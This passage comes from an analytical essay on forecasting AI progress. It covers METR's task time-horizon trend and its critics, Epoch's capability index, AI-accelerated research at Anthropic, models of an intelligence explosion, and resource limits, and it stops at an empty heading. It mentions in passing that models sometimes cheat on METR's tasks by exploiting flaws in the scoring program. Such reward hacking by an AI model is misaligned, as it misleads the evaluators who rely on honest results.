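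Computing power also affects which algorithms people can discover. Epoch AI points out that many methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power to run them properly. Moravec saw something similar in robotics. His computers stayed at about a million instructions per second until around 1990, and robots began to drive long distances once they had 100 times as much computing power. This is evidence against McCarthy's view that the field was mainly short of ideas, but we can't infer from it how much computing power the next ability will need.

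Experts who have studied the same trends in computing still disagree widely. For *AI Timelines*, Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil estimated how long it would take until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was four years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

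## Is there a Moore's law for the length of tasks AI can complete?

The length of software tasks that AI models can complete has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but forecasters don't know the rate precisely. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, first found that the length doubled about every seven months. Its January 2026 estimates of the doubling time range from 89 to 196 days, depending on the year the trend line starts. Forecasters also can't easily tell whether growth is exponential or faster, because the best models can now do most of the tasks used for those estimates. Models do much worse on real research work than on METR's tests.

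### From human working time to a trend line

Most AI tests are useful for only a few years, because models soon score close to 100% and nobody can compare their scores on the next, harder test with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem by measuring the difficulty of every task in human working time, which puts a one-second task and an eight-hour task on the same scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

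METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length. METR then lets each AI model attempt each task about six to eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

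The next step is to fit a curve to the model's results. METR assumes that the chance of success depends on the logarithm of human time, which gives

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is one half) and β measures how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Because many tasks are variants of each other, METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of sixteen counts as four tasks.

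Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against each leading model's release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a two-hour time horizon also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

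### One trend, three doubling times

Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* reported that, in the first results, models almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, but only about 10% of tasks that take more than four hours. The time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to an article in The Indian Express, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said METR had not expected the trend to be so clear or so straight.

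METR (2026) then enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and calculated the doubling time again:

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend is steeper in recent years with either set of tasks. But switching to the new tasks also made the trend steeper over the same years, even though the models themselves hadn't changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The first row hardly changed because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them.

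In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made every curve slightly too flat. METR (2026) reports that this cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The doubling times in the table predate the correction, but it probably changes them little. The best model's time horizon doubled about six times, from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cutting the later figure by 20% would remove about a third of a doubling and lengthen the doubling time since 2024 from 89 to 94 days.

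### How soon could AI do a month of work?

In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a corrected time horizon of almost exactly 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, and

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings.

The first column of dates in the table is based on 3.8 doublings at each of METR's doubling times. The second starts from 7 hours and 11 minutes, the result for Opus 4.6 if METR counts only tasks it has never published. The third shows when a model would complete 80% of month-long tasks instead of half. It starts from the 80% time horizon for Opus 4.6, a little over an hour, and is based on the assumption that the doubling times are the same.

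| Doubling time | From 12 hours | From 7 hours 11 minutes | At 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | March 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | July 2028 | Late 2029 |

The choice of doubling time moves the first date by 13 months, while removing the published tasks moves it by only two to five months. Requiring 80% reliability delays it by 10 to 22 months.

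The starting point is less certain than it looks in the table. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. With the middle doubling time of 131 days, AI would first complete a month-long task in November 2027 if we start from the lower end of that interval, and would have done so in July 2026 if we start from the upper end. None of the 228 tasks in the test takes a person more than 30 hours, so the test could not have confirmed either date.

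### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, published a forecast of the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. The record was then about five hours. She estimated that the trend since 2019 would raise it to a little under 20 hours, but she set her median higher because growth might have sped up.

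On 5 March she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the forecast already felt much too low. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours with ten months of the year to go. She didn't take that figure literally, but noted that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, four of them reliably. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

Nearly all the difference between Cotra's two forecasts comes from the doubling time. Opus 4.5, which held the record in January, came out 13 months before the end of 2026. Starting from its five hours, doubling every 196 days gives about 21 hours by the end of the year, every 131 days gives 42, and every 89 days gives 115. Cotra relied mostly on the trend with the longest history, and METR published the two faster rates on the new tasks two weeks after her forecast. Relying on the longest history would have been good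 practice if the rate of progress were stable, since Farmer and Lafond found that longer histories improved their cost forecasts. It is a mistake when the rate has changed, and a forecaster in January had about two years of data to decide whether it had.

Cotra also doubts that the measure will make sense for much longer tasks. Unlike the debugging of one small program, a year-long software project can usefully be divided into many shorter tasks for a team. If AI models can do those tasks and keep good enough records, they might complete very long projects without a further increase in their time horizon. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because people who understand a whole project make better decisions about its parts. METR excludes the most obvious cases by, for example, counting 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks.

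### Exponential, faster or levelling off?

METR found that an exponential fitted the data for models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But the newer doubling times are shorter for more recent periods, as they would be if growth were faster than exponential. One Useful Thing, a newsletter by the business professor Ethan Mollick, claimed in mid-2026 that METR's measure and two others were all rising "at a better than exponential rate".

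Three scenarios show how much the shape of the curve matters. In each, the task length starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and first doubles in 131 days. Each later doubling then takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Each doubling takes | 167 hours (one month) | 12,288 hours (about six years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | April 2027 | June 2028 |
| The same time | June 2027 | September 2029 |
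| 10% more time | August 2027 | October 2031 |

For tasks of a month, the three curves differ by about four months. For tasks of six working years they differ by more than three years, even though all three start with the same recent data and nearly the same slope. The fastest curve also reaches infinity in September 2029, because

131 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1,310 days.

It must therefore fail before then, as the curve for the size of warships did in the 1860s.

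The best-known forecast with an accelerating curve is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. One argument for such a curve is that better AI speeds up AI research. METR's study of Anthropic, described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimated that the scores of the company's models on a broad index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Another argument is Cotra's point about dividing up long projects, since going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks might require less new ability than going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks.

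These are reasons to take faster growth seriously, but the time horizons are weak evidence for it. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that once the best model can complete nearly all the tasks in a test, we can't use the test to determine whether the recent acceleration is real or a statistical artefact. The assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time may also be wrong. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without this assumption and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both count as a tenfold improvement.

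The best models crossed that easy stretch mostly in 2023 and 2024, which probably made progress look faster than it was. But the easy stretch doesn't explain all of the speed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later. Both are beyond the easy stretch, and the time horizon still doubled about every 113 days between them, much faster than the rate since 2019.

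METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small changes in early data can produce very different estimates of the limit. The second reason is sound, but it also means that the data can't rule out a limit. Suppose the time horizon were following an S-curve that levels off at 100 hours. At 12 hours it would be only 12% below the exponential it started on, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is far too wide to reveal a gap that small.

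### What can move a time horizon?

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its time horizons, often a factor of two in either direction. Long tasks are the main weakness. The January set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the lengths of the other 26. About 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. METR is most likely to have overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks, which raises the time horizons of the best models. Its rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

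A few tasks can make a large difference. The 40% drop for Opus 4.6 on unpublished tasks came almost entirely from excluding a handful of machine learning problems on which it did exceptionally well. METR's staff also review suspicious attempts by hand and decide how to score those in which a model cheats, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Near the top of the range, a few of these decisions can affect the result.

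The shape of the fitted curve can cause a model's time horizon to fall when its results improve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks of under 15 minutes with successes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve has only one slope, so when a model unexpectedly fails a few very easy tasks, the whole curve flattens to fit those failures and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% time horizon of recent models by up to 35%.

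Most of these problems matter less for forecast dates than for estimated task lengths, because reducing the lengths by 40% delays the forecast by only about three-quarters of a doubling time. They matter more for the claim that growth is accelerating, since most of the corrections lower the newest models' results more than the older ones'.

Nathan Witkin makes a broader objection in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, so we can learn almost nothing from the chart. The tasks are cleaner than real work. But if every human time were double the true figure, correcting the error would halve all the time horizons and leave the doubling time unchanged. The bias would have to grow with task length to create a false trend. That may be happening among the longest tasks, but it can hardly explain an increase from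 seconds to hours.

METR agrees with part of the criticism. It says that its human completion times are probably too long for experts who already know a project, and that its results describe what a new employee or contractor could do.

### Half the time or most of the time

Another objection is that nobody would employ a programmer who fails half the time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued that a chart based on 50% success does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with current AI. METR initially measured Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes for 50% success, but only 27 minutes for 80% success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

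Those two figures also give the slope of the curve. The 80% time horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), so β was about 0.58, and the 99% time horizon would be

289 minutes × (1/99)^(1/0.58) ≈ 6 seconds.

That number is not credible because it depends entirely on the shape of the curve where the curve fits badly. METR gives a similar reason for not publishing 99% time horizons. Estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and the estimates would be highly sensitive to broken tasks. METR expects 99% time horizons to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is plausible, but similar growth at 50% and 80% does not establish the trend at 99%, and Marcus is right that the evidence at 99% is missing.

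Reliability matters more when the work takes longer to check. A model that succeeds half the time at an eight-hour task saves a great deal of labour if a person can check the result in five minutes, but it may save none if checking takes as long as doing the task.

### From tests to research work

METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but with very different time horizons, and expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Even within software, results from 2026 vary widely. According to One Useful Thing, Epoch AI found that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone for 14 hours, could build a software package that would take a person 2 to 17 weeks, though such projects have unusually precise specifications.

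Ordinary research is at the other extreme. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

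*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these data and similar figures from Google to argue that METR's chart and *AI 2027* badly mislead people about real work. Naam calculates that, for the same models at 80% success, extrapolating METR's chart gives time horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure, and *AI 2027* gives horizons 111 times as long. He also finds that the internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either predicts.

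We can roughly check the last claim by fitting METR's formula to the table above, using the geometric mean of each range. The 50% time horizon for OpenAI's research tasks rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% time horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. On this evidence, Naam is right about reliable performance and the level, but the 50% time horizon was growing almost as fast on real research tasks as on METR's tests.

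The calculation uses only two data points per month, and the 80% figures lie far outside the ranges that OpenAI reports. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible for anybody. If 10% were impossible, a model would have to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam derives his METR figures from a different index of AI capability instead of from METR's own tests of the same models, which weakens his comparison.

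METR found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. In a 2025 randomised trial, software developers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. METR's follow-up in early 2026 estimated an actual speedup of about 20%, according to The Indian Express.

METR has tried to cover some of what was missing with its newest tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR's staff considered none of the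 models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Is the chart now a target?

METR's chart doesn't give companies dates to meet, as semiconductor roadmaps did, but companies do compete over it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores", and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars partly in the hope that the curve will continue. This shows they care about the result, but they would want better programming models even if METR didn't exist.

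A chip maker could keep up with Moore's law only by putting more components on a chip, but an AI company could raise its models' time horizons by training them on tasks like METR's, without making them much better at other work. *How to game the METR plot* explains why this might be easy. When it appeared, only 14 tasks fell in the range that determined the best models' results, so one or two extra successes could raise a time horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity exercises or machine learning problems, and a company can pay specialist firms to produce similar tasks for training.

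It argues that companies train on these kinds of tasks anyway, for commercial reasons, so METR happens to measure what they are working hardest to improve. It does not accuse them of doing this to improve their scores. OpenAI has openly aimed its Codex models at such skills.

Outright memorisation probably doesn't explain much of the trend. Only about 15% of METR's tasks are public, and for most models leaving them out changes the 50% time horizon by no more than 5 to 10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, even though Opus 4.6 did unusually well on some. But the private tasks are of the same kinds as the public ones, so this comparison can't show whether the skill carries over to other work. OpenAI's research tasks are better evidence on that question, and they suggest the ability carries over but at a much lower level.

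### Beside Moore's early chart

When Moore first extrapolated his trend in 1965, he had five data points over six years. METR has seven years of data, which is about 13 doublings at 196 days each. The transistor counts of Intel's processors took 29 years to double that many times, and the trend continued through recessions and several changes of design. Moore's successors argued about whether the doubling time was 12, 18 or 24 months, and METR's estimates also vary by a factor of two.

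The measures are much less alike. Anyone can recount the components on an old chip and get the same answer, whereas GPT-4's time horizon more than halved when METR changed its tasks. METR also has to keep creating harder tasks to extend the chart, and each new set changes what the chart measures. According to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, time horizons doubled eight times after GPT-4, "and then the benchmark ran out".

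Moore also explained his trend in 1975 by dividing the growth into larger chips, finer lines and cleverer layouts, and he used this breakdown to predict a slowdown. The nearest equivalent for time horizons is the error rate. METR's researchers noticed that models have more trouble stringing together many actions than completing any single step. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of completing about 7 steps in a row, while at 99% it has an even chance of completing about 69. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore lets the model complete tasks roughly ten times as long. This explains how small gains in accuracy can produce large gains in time horizon, but not why errors should halve at regular intervals.

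Growth in training compute is one possible explanation for the trend. Epoch AI recently estimated that training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, which means it doubles every 197 days, almost exactly the doubling time of time horizons since 2019. The match may be a coincidence, since any two quantities that change exponentially can look connected, as cost and cumulative production do in Wright's law. If the connection is real, the trend depends on companies continuing to spend much more on each generation of models.

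Since 2023, however, time horizons have grown faster than training compute. Newsroom America credits much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training works best when a program can check the answers automatically, which is also how METR scored the tasks behind its doubling times.

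## How should long-range AI forecasts allow for both trends and branches?

A long-range AI forecast can allow for both trends and branches by using several trend lines, one for each way development might go, and giving each a probability. A single line fails when a new kind of model or a change in research effort alters the rate of progress, as seems to have happened in 2024. People who extended the faster trend after that have forecast progress more accurately than most experts. It is still unclear whether AI will speed up its own development enough to outpace that trend, or whether companies will first run short of money, chips or data. The range of plausible dates is therefore much wider than one line suggests.

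### Graphics chips, transformers and reasoning models

Researchers had most of the basic methods for training neural networks by the late 1980s. Neural networks became the dominant approach to AI only after 2012, when researchers began training them on graphics processors, which were made for video games and can do many multiplications at once. In 2020 the AI researcher Sara Hooker called this kind of luck a "hardware lottery", in which an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better.

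Companies now design chips for neural networks, so an idea that needs a different chip has trouble competing, much as in Arthur's lock-in. Hooker's argument is hard to test because nobody knows how the losing ideas would have done on chips made for them. But someone in 2005 could have forecast the price of computing accurately without knowing which kind of AI would benefit.

In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Earlier models read a text one word at a time, which left much of a graphics chip idle. A transformer processes all the words of a training text at once, which made much larger training runs practical.

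Reasoning models followed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the resulting gains came largely without larger training runs. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 10% to 25% between January and October 2025. A forecaster who looked only at training compute would have missed much of this improvement.

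### The break of April 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models on one scale by combining their results on many tests. It is based on a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a steepness α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. Because many models have been tested on overlapping sets of tests, Epoch AI can compare an old model with a new one even if no single test suits both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. A single scale hides differences between a model's abilities, such as mathematics and writing.

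Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* considers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and fits two joined straight lines to the 17 that set a record. Of the 5,000 dates tested for the break between the lines, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared error. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, which is 85% faster, although the headline figure is 90%.

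Two lines fitted the data better than one, even after a penalty for the extra parameters, and did so in 80 to 90% of random resamples, depending on the penalty. The size and date of the break are less certain, with 90% ranges of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* quotes a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that five points correspond to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, the two slopes imply a doubling about every seven months before the break and every four months after it, close to METR's own slower and faster estimates.

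The faster line also fits one later result better than the old slope does. The best model in Epoch's 2025 data was Gemini 3 Pro, at 154 points in November. From there, the faster line's 15.5 points a year gives about 167 for mid-September 2026, while the old slope gives 161. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra led at that point with 166. Epoch recalculates the index as new results come in, so a difference of a point or two means little.

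### Do reasoning models explain the break?

At first sight, the dates fit poorly. OpenAI released o1-preview five months after the best estimate of the break, and a few weeks after the end of the 90% range. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on LessWrong, raises the same problem with METR's data. The faster trend in that data seems to begin in February or March 2024, and it includes several non-reasoning models.

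But the date of the break may be misleading, because GPT-4 was so far ahead of other models when it was released. In Epoch's table, the record rose by only 1.5 points in the 13 months after GPT-4, then by five points in six weeks, when Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, took the lead. A long stall followed by rapid catching up can shift a fitted break towards the end of the stall. Epoch's analysis of METR's time horizons puts the break in October 2024, just after o1-preview, and finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%.

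Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) contains a better test. Researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On three of four measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models had made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. Katja Grace noticed the same combination of a jump and a new slope in many older technologies.

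The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Progress may therefore have sped up much less on work that is harder to check.

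Reasoning models are probably a large part of the explanation, but companies also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer around the same time, and the data can't separate the effects of these changes. Nobody could have drawn the second line before the new models existed, but in late 2024 a forecaster could have started a new line for them and given it some weight, instead of averaging them into the old trend.

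### How much is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI does more of the research, progress could outpace even the faster trend. The best evidence so far that this has begun is METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled. METR's staff spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and compared its recent rate on well-specified tasks with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the recent rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

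Taken at face value, these figures mean that without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, and that AI multiplies its progress by about 1.7. The 1.7-fold gain is far below the 12-fold gain in personal productivity that employees reported in informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The two can differ this much partly because an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

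The estimate depends on which models METR includes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speedup falls to 1.4 times with models from all developers, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 with other methods. The acceleration is also clearest when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, which may explain why the public record in September was still on the line fitted to data from 2024 and 2025.

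Outsiders can't check the most important step because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics who think the real cause of the acceleration is Anthropic's growing spending on computing, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but wouldn't explain why it lasted.

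The result surprised some specialists. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### When would the feedback run away?

Doubling the rate of progress once is another change of slope. An "intelligence explosion" would require each improvement to make the next one come sooner. The model used earlier for chip research shows the difference, with one more exponent, λ, for how much extra researchers help:

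growth rate of A = α × S^λ / A^β.

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, S is the number of researchers and β measures how much harder progress becomes. Suppose AI models do all the research on a fixed set of chips. If doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, S is proportional to A, and

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β).

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The ratio λ/β is usually called r. Tom Davidson, who studies the subject at the research group Forethought, explains how to estimate it from past data in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026):

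r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

The threshold is an r of 1, above which each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 21% less time than the last when r is 1.5, and 35% more when r is 0.7.

A high r does not guarantee an explosion. Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips imply an r of about 5, but chip density never exploded, because denser chips did not automatically supply more researchers. Companies had to pay for more researchers out of sales.

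Davidson's article describes a flaw in the usual estimate. Some algorithms save more computing in large training runs than in small ones. If a company uses a newly discovered algorithm of this kind to train a much larger model, some of the measured gain comes from the extra computing. In his invented example, the 2026 model uses 3 × 10^25 operations and the algorithms of 2025 would have needed 10^26 to match it, a gain of 3.3 times. If the company tests the new algorithms at the 2025 scale instead, the gain is 2.5 times.

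He thinks the real correction is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months. But in his example, the correction lowers the growth rate of efficiency, and so r, by 24%. That would reduce an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9, below the threshold of 1. Even a modest correction can matter if r is close to 1, and he asks companies to publish the data needed to calculate it.

Naam thinks the feedback is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. Much of his case concerns λ. Davidson and Daniel Eth assumed in an illustrative model that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so their λ is 1. Alan Chan and colleagues assumed that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, so their λ is about 1.4. Naam objects that many AI agents working in parallel have made much smaller gains on hard problems in tests. At OpenAI, researchers used 124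 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If tokens stood for researchers and experiments for progress, λ would be about 0.1.

That is too pessimistic as an estimate of λ, because the extra tokens may have gone into better experiments, and the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a million copies of a model do the work of a million scientists. Past values of r come from a period when companies added human researchers and chips together, so they may not apply when companies add only copies of the same model.

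Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes two further arguments. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, which suggests that β is substantial. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from failing at four-digit sums to solving famous problems in about three years. Patel's comparison works best for the parts of AI research that a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster, and is weaker for choosing which expensive training run to try next.

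Fairly good evidence now supports a temporary speedup, at least at one company. Very little evidence supports a runaway, but nobody has measured r well enough to rule it out.

### Money, chips and data

Progress could also fall below the trend. Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending and longer training runs, which together supply about 2.7-fold growth a year. If spending supplied all of that, the cost of the largest training run would rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in about seven years. Spending can't grow at that rate indefinitely. If spending and the length of training runs stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as computing gets cheaper, doubling about every two and a half years instead of every six and a half months.

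There was little sign of a chip shortage in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the computing power of the AI chips Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters. But we can't infer anything about electricity or about chip supply in 2030 from one company's shipments over one quarter.

Data may be a tighter limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that companies can generate endless practice problems in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. For most other work, they need examples from people or the real world, and models need far more examples than people do. A new method that learned from fewer examples would remove this limit, so the forecast for data depends on whether someone finds another branch.

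METR saw no major obstacle to Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months in algorithms, computing or data. Infobae reports that METR changed its view of these obstacles several times during the study and has little confidence in the conclusion.

### Choosing to slow down

Companies can also choose to depart from the trend. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after a security incident, and in September it announced a broader pause with no fixed end. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes an essay of 12 September in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not.

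A short pause has little effect on a long forecast. If the whole industry stopped for two weeks, the index would lose about 0.6 points, far less than the uncertainty in any model's score. A six-month stop would delay every later date by about six months. An agreement that permanently halved the rate of progress would double the remaining wait, so lasting rules matter much more to a forecast than pauses. So far there is no sign of such a slowdown. METR's study covered the weeks before and after Amodei's essay, and his own company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

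### Who forecast the last 18 months best?

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts since early 2025 with what happened. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI was a real possibility by 2030. Many of the forecasts come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions). Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

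| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
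| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | Claimed in September 2026, not yet formally validated |

Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that developments they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. These leaders had seen unreleased models, which helps with short-term forecasts, but they also profit from optimism. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

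The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* also did well. The organisation estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, so something placed 30 months after publication would happen after 33 to 43 months. The organisation graded its own forecast, but at least one number is easy to check. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Naam disputes the grade because OpenAI's models could work alone on real research tasks for far less time than the scenario implied.

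Whether extending a trend beat expert judgement depended on the starting date, and choosing that date is itself a judgement. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old rate and the new one. A forecaster who extended only the data since April 2024, then about a year's worth, would probably have beaten him. One who started two years back, with GPT-4, would have found a rise of about eight points a year on Epoch's index, close to the old rate, and would have done worse.

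Eighteen months is long enough to reject the old slope, because lines rising at 8.3 and 15.5 points a year end up 11 points apart, and the margin of error for a leading model is only three or four points either way. But the AI results don't show that trends beat experts in general, because time horizons, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro all measure mathematics or programming, and a single acceleration explains most of the misses. The energy forecasts that Meng and colleagues tested had the same weakness, since one change across the sector made almost all of them too pessimistic. The AI results also don't test forecasts for 2035 or 2040, where input limits and government decisions have much more time to affect the outcome.

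### A forecast with three branches

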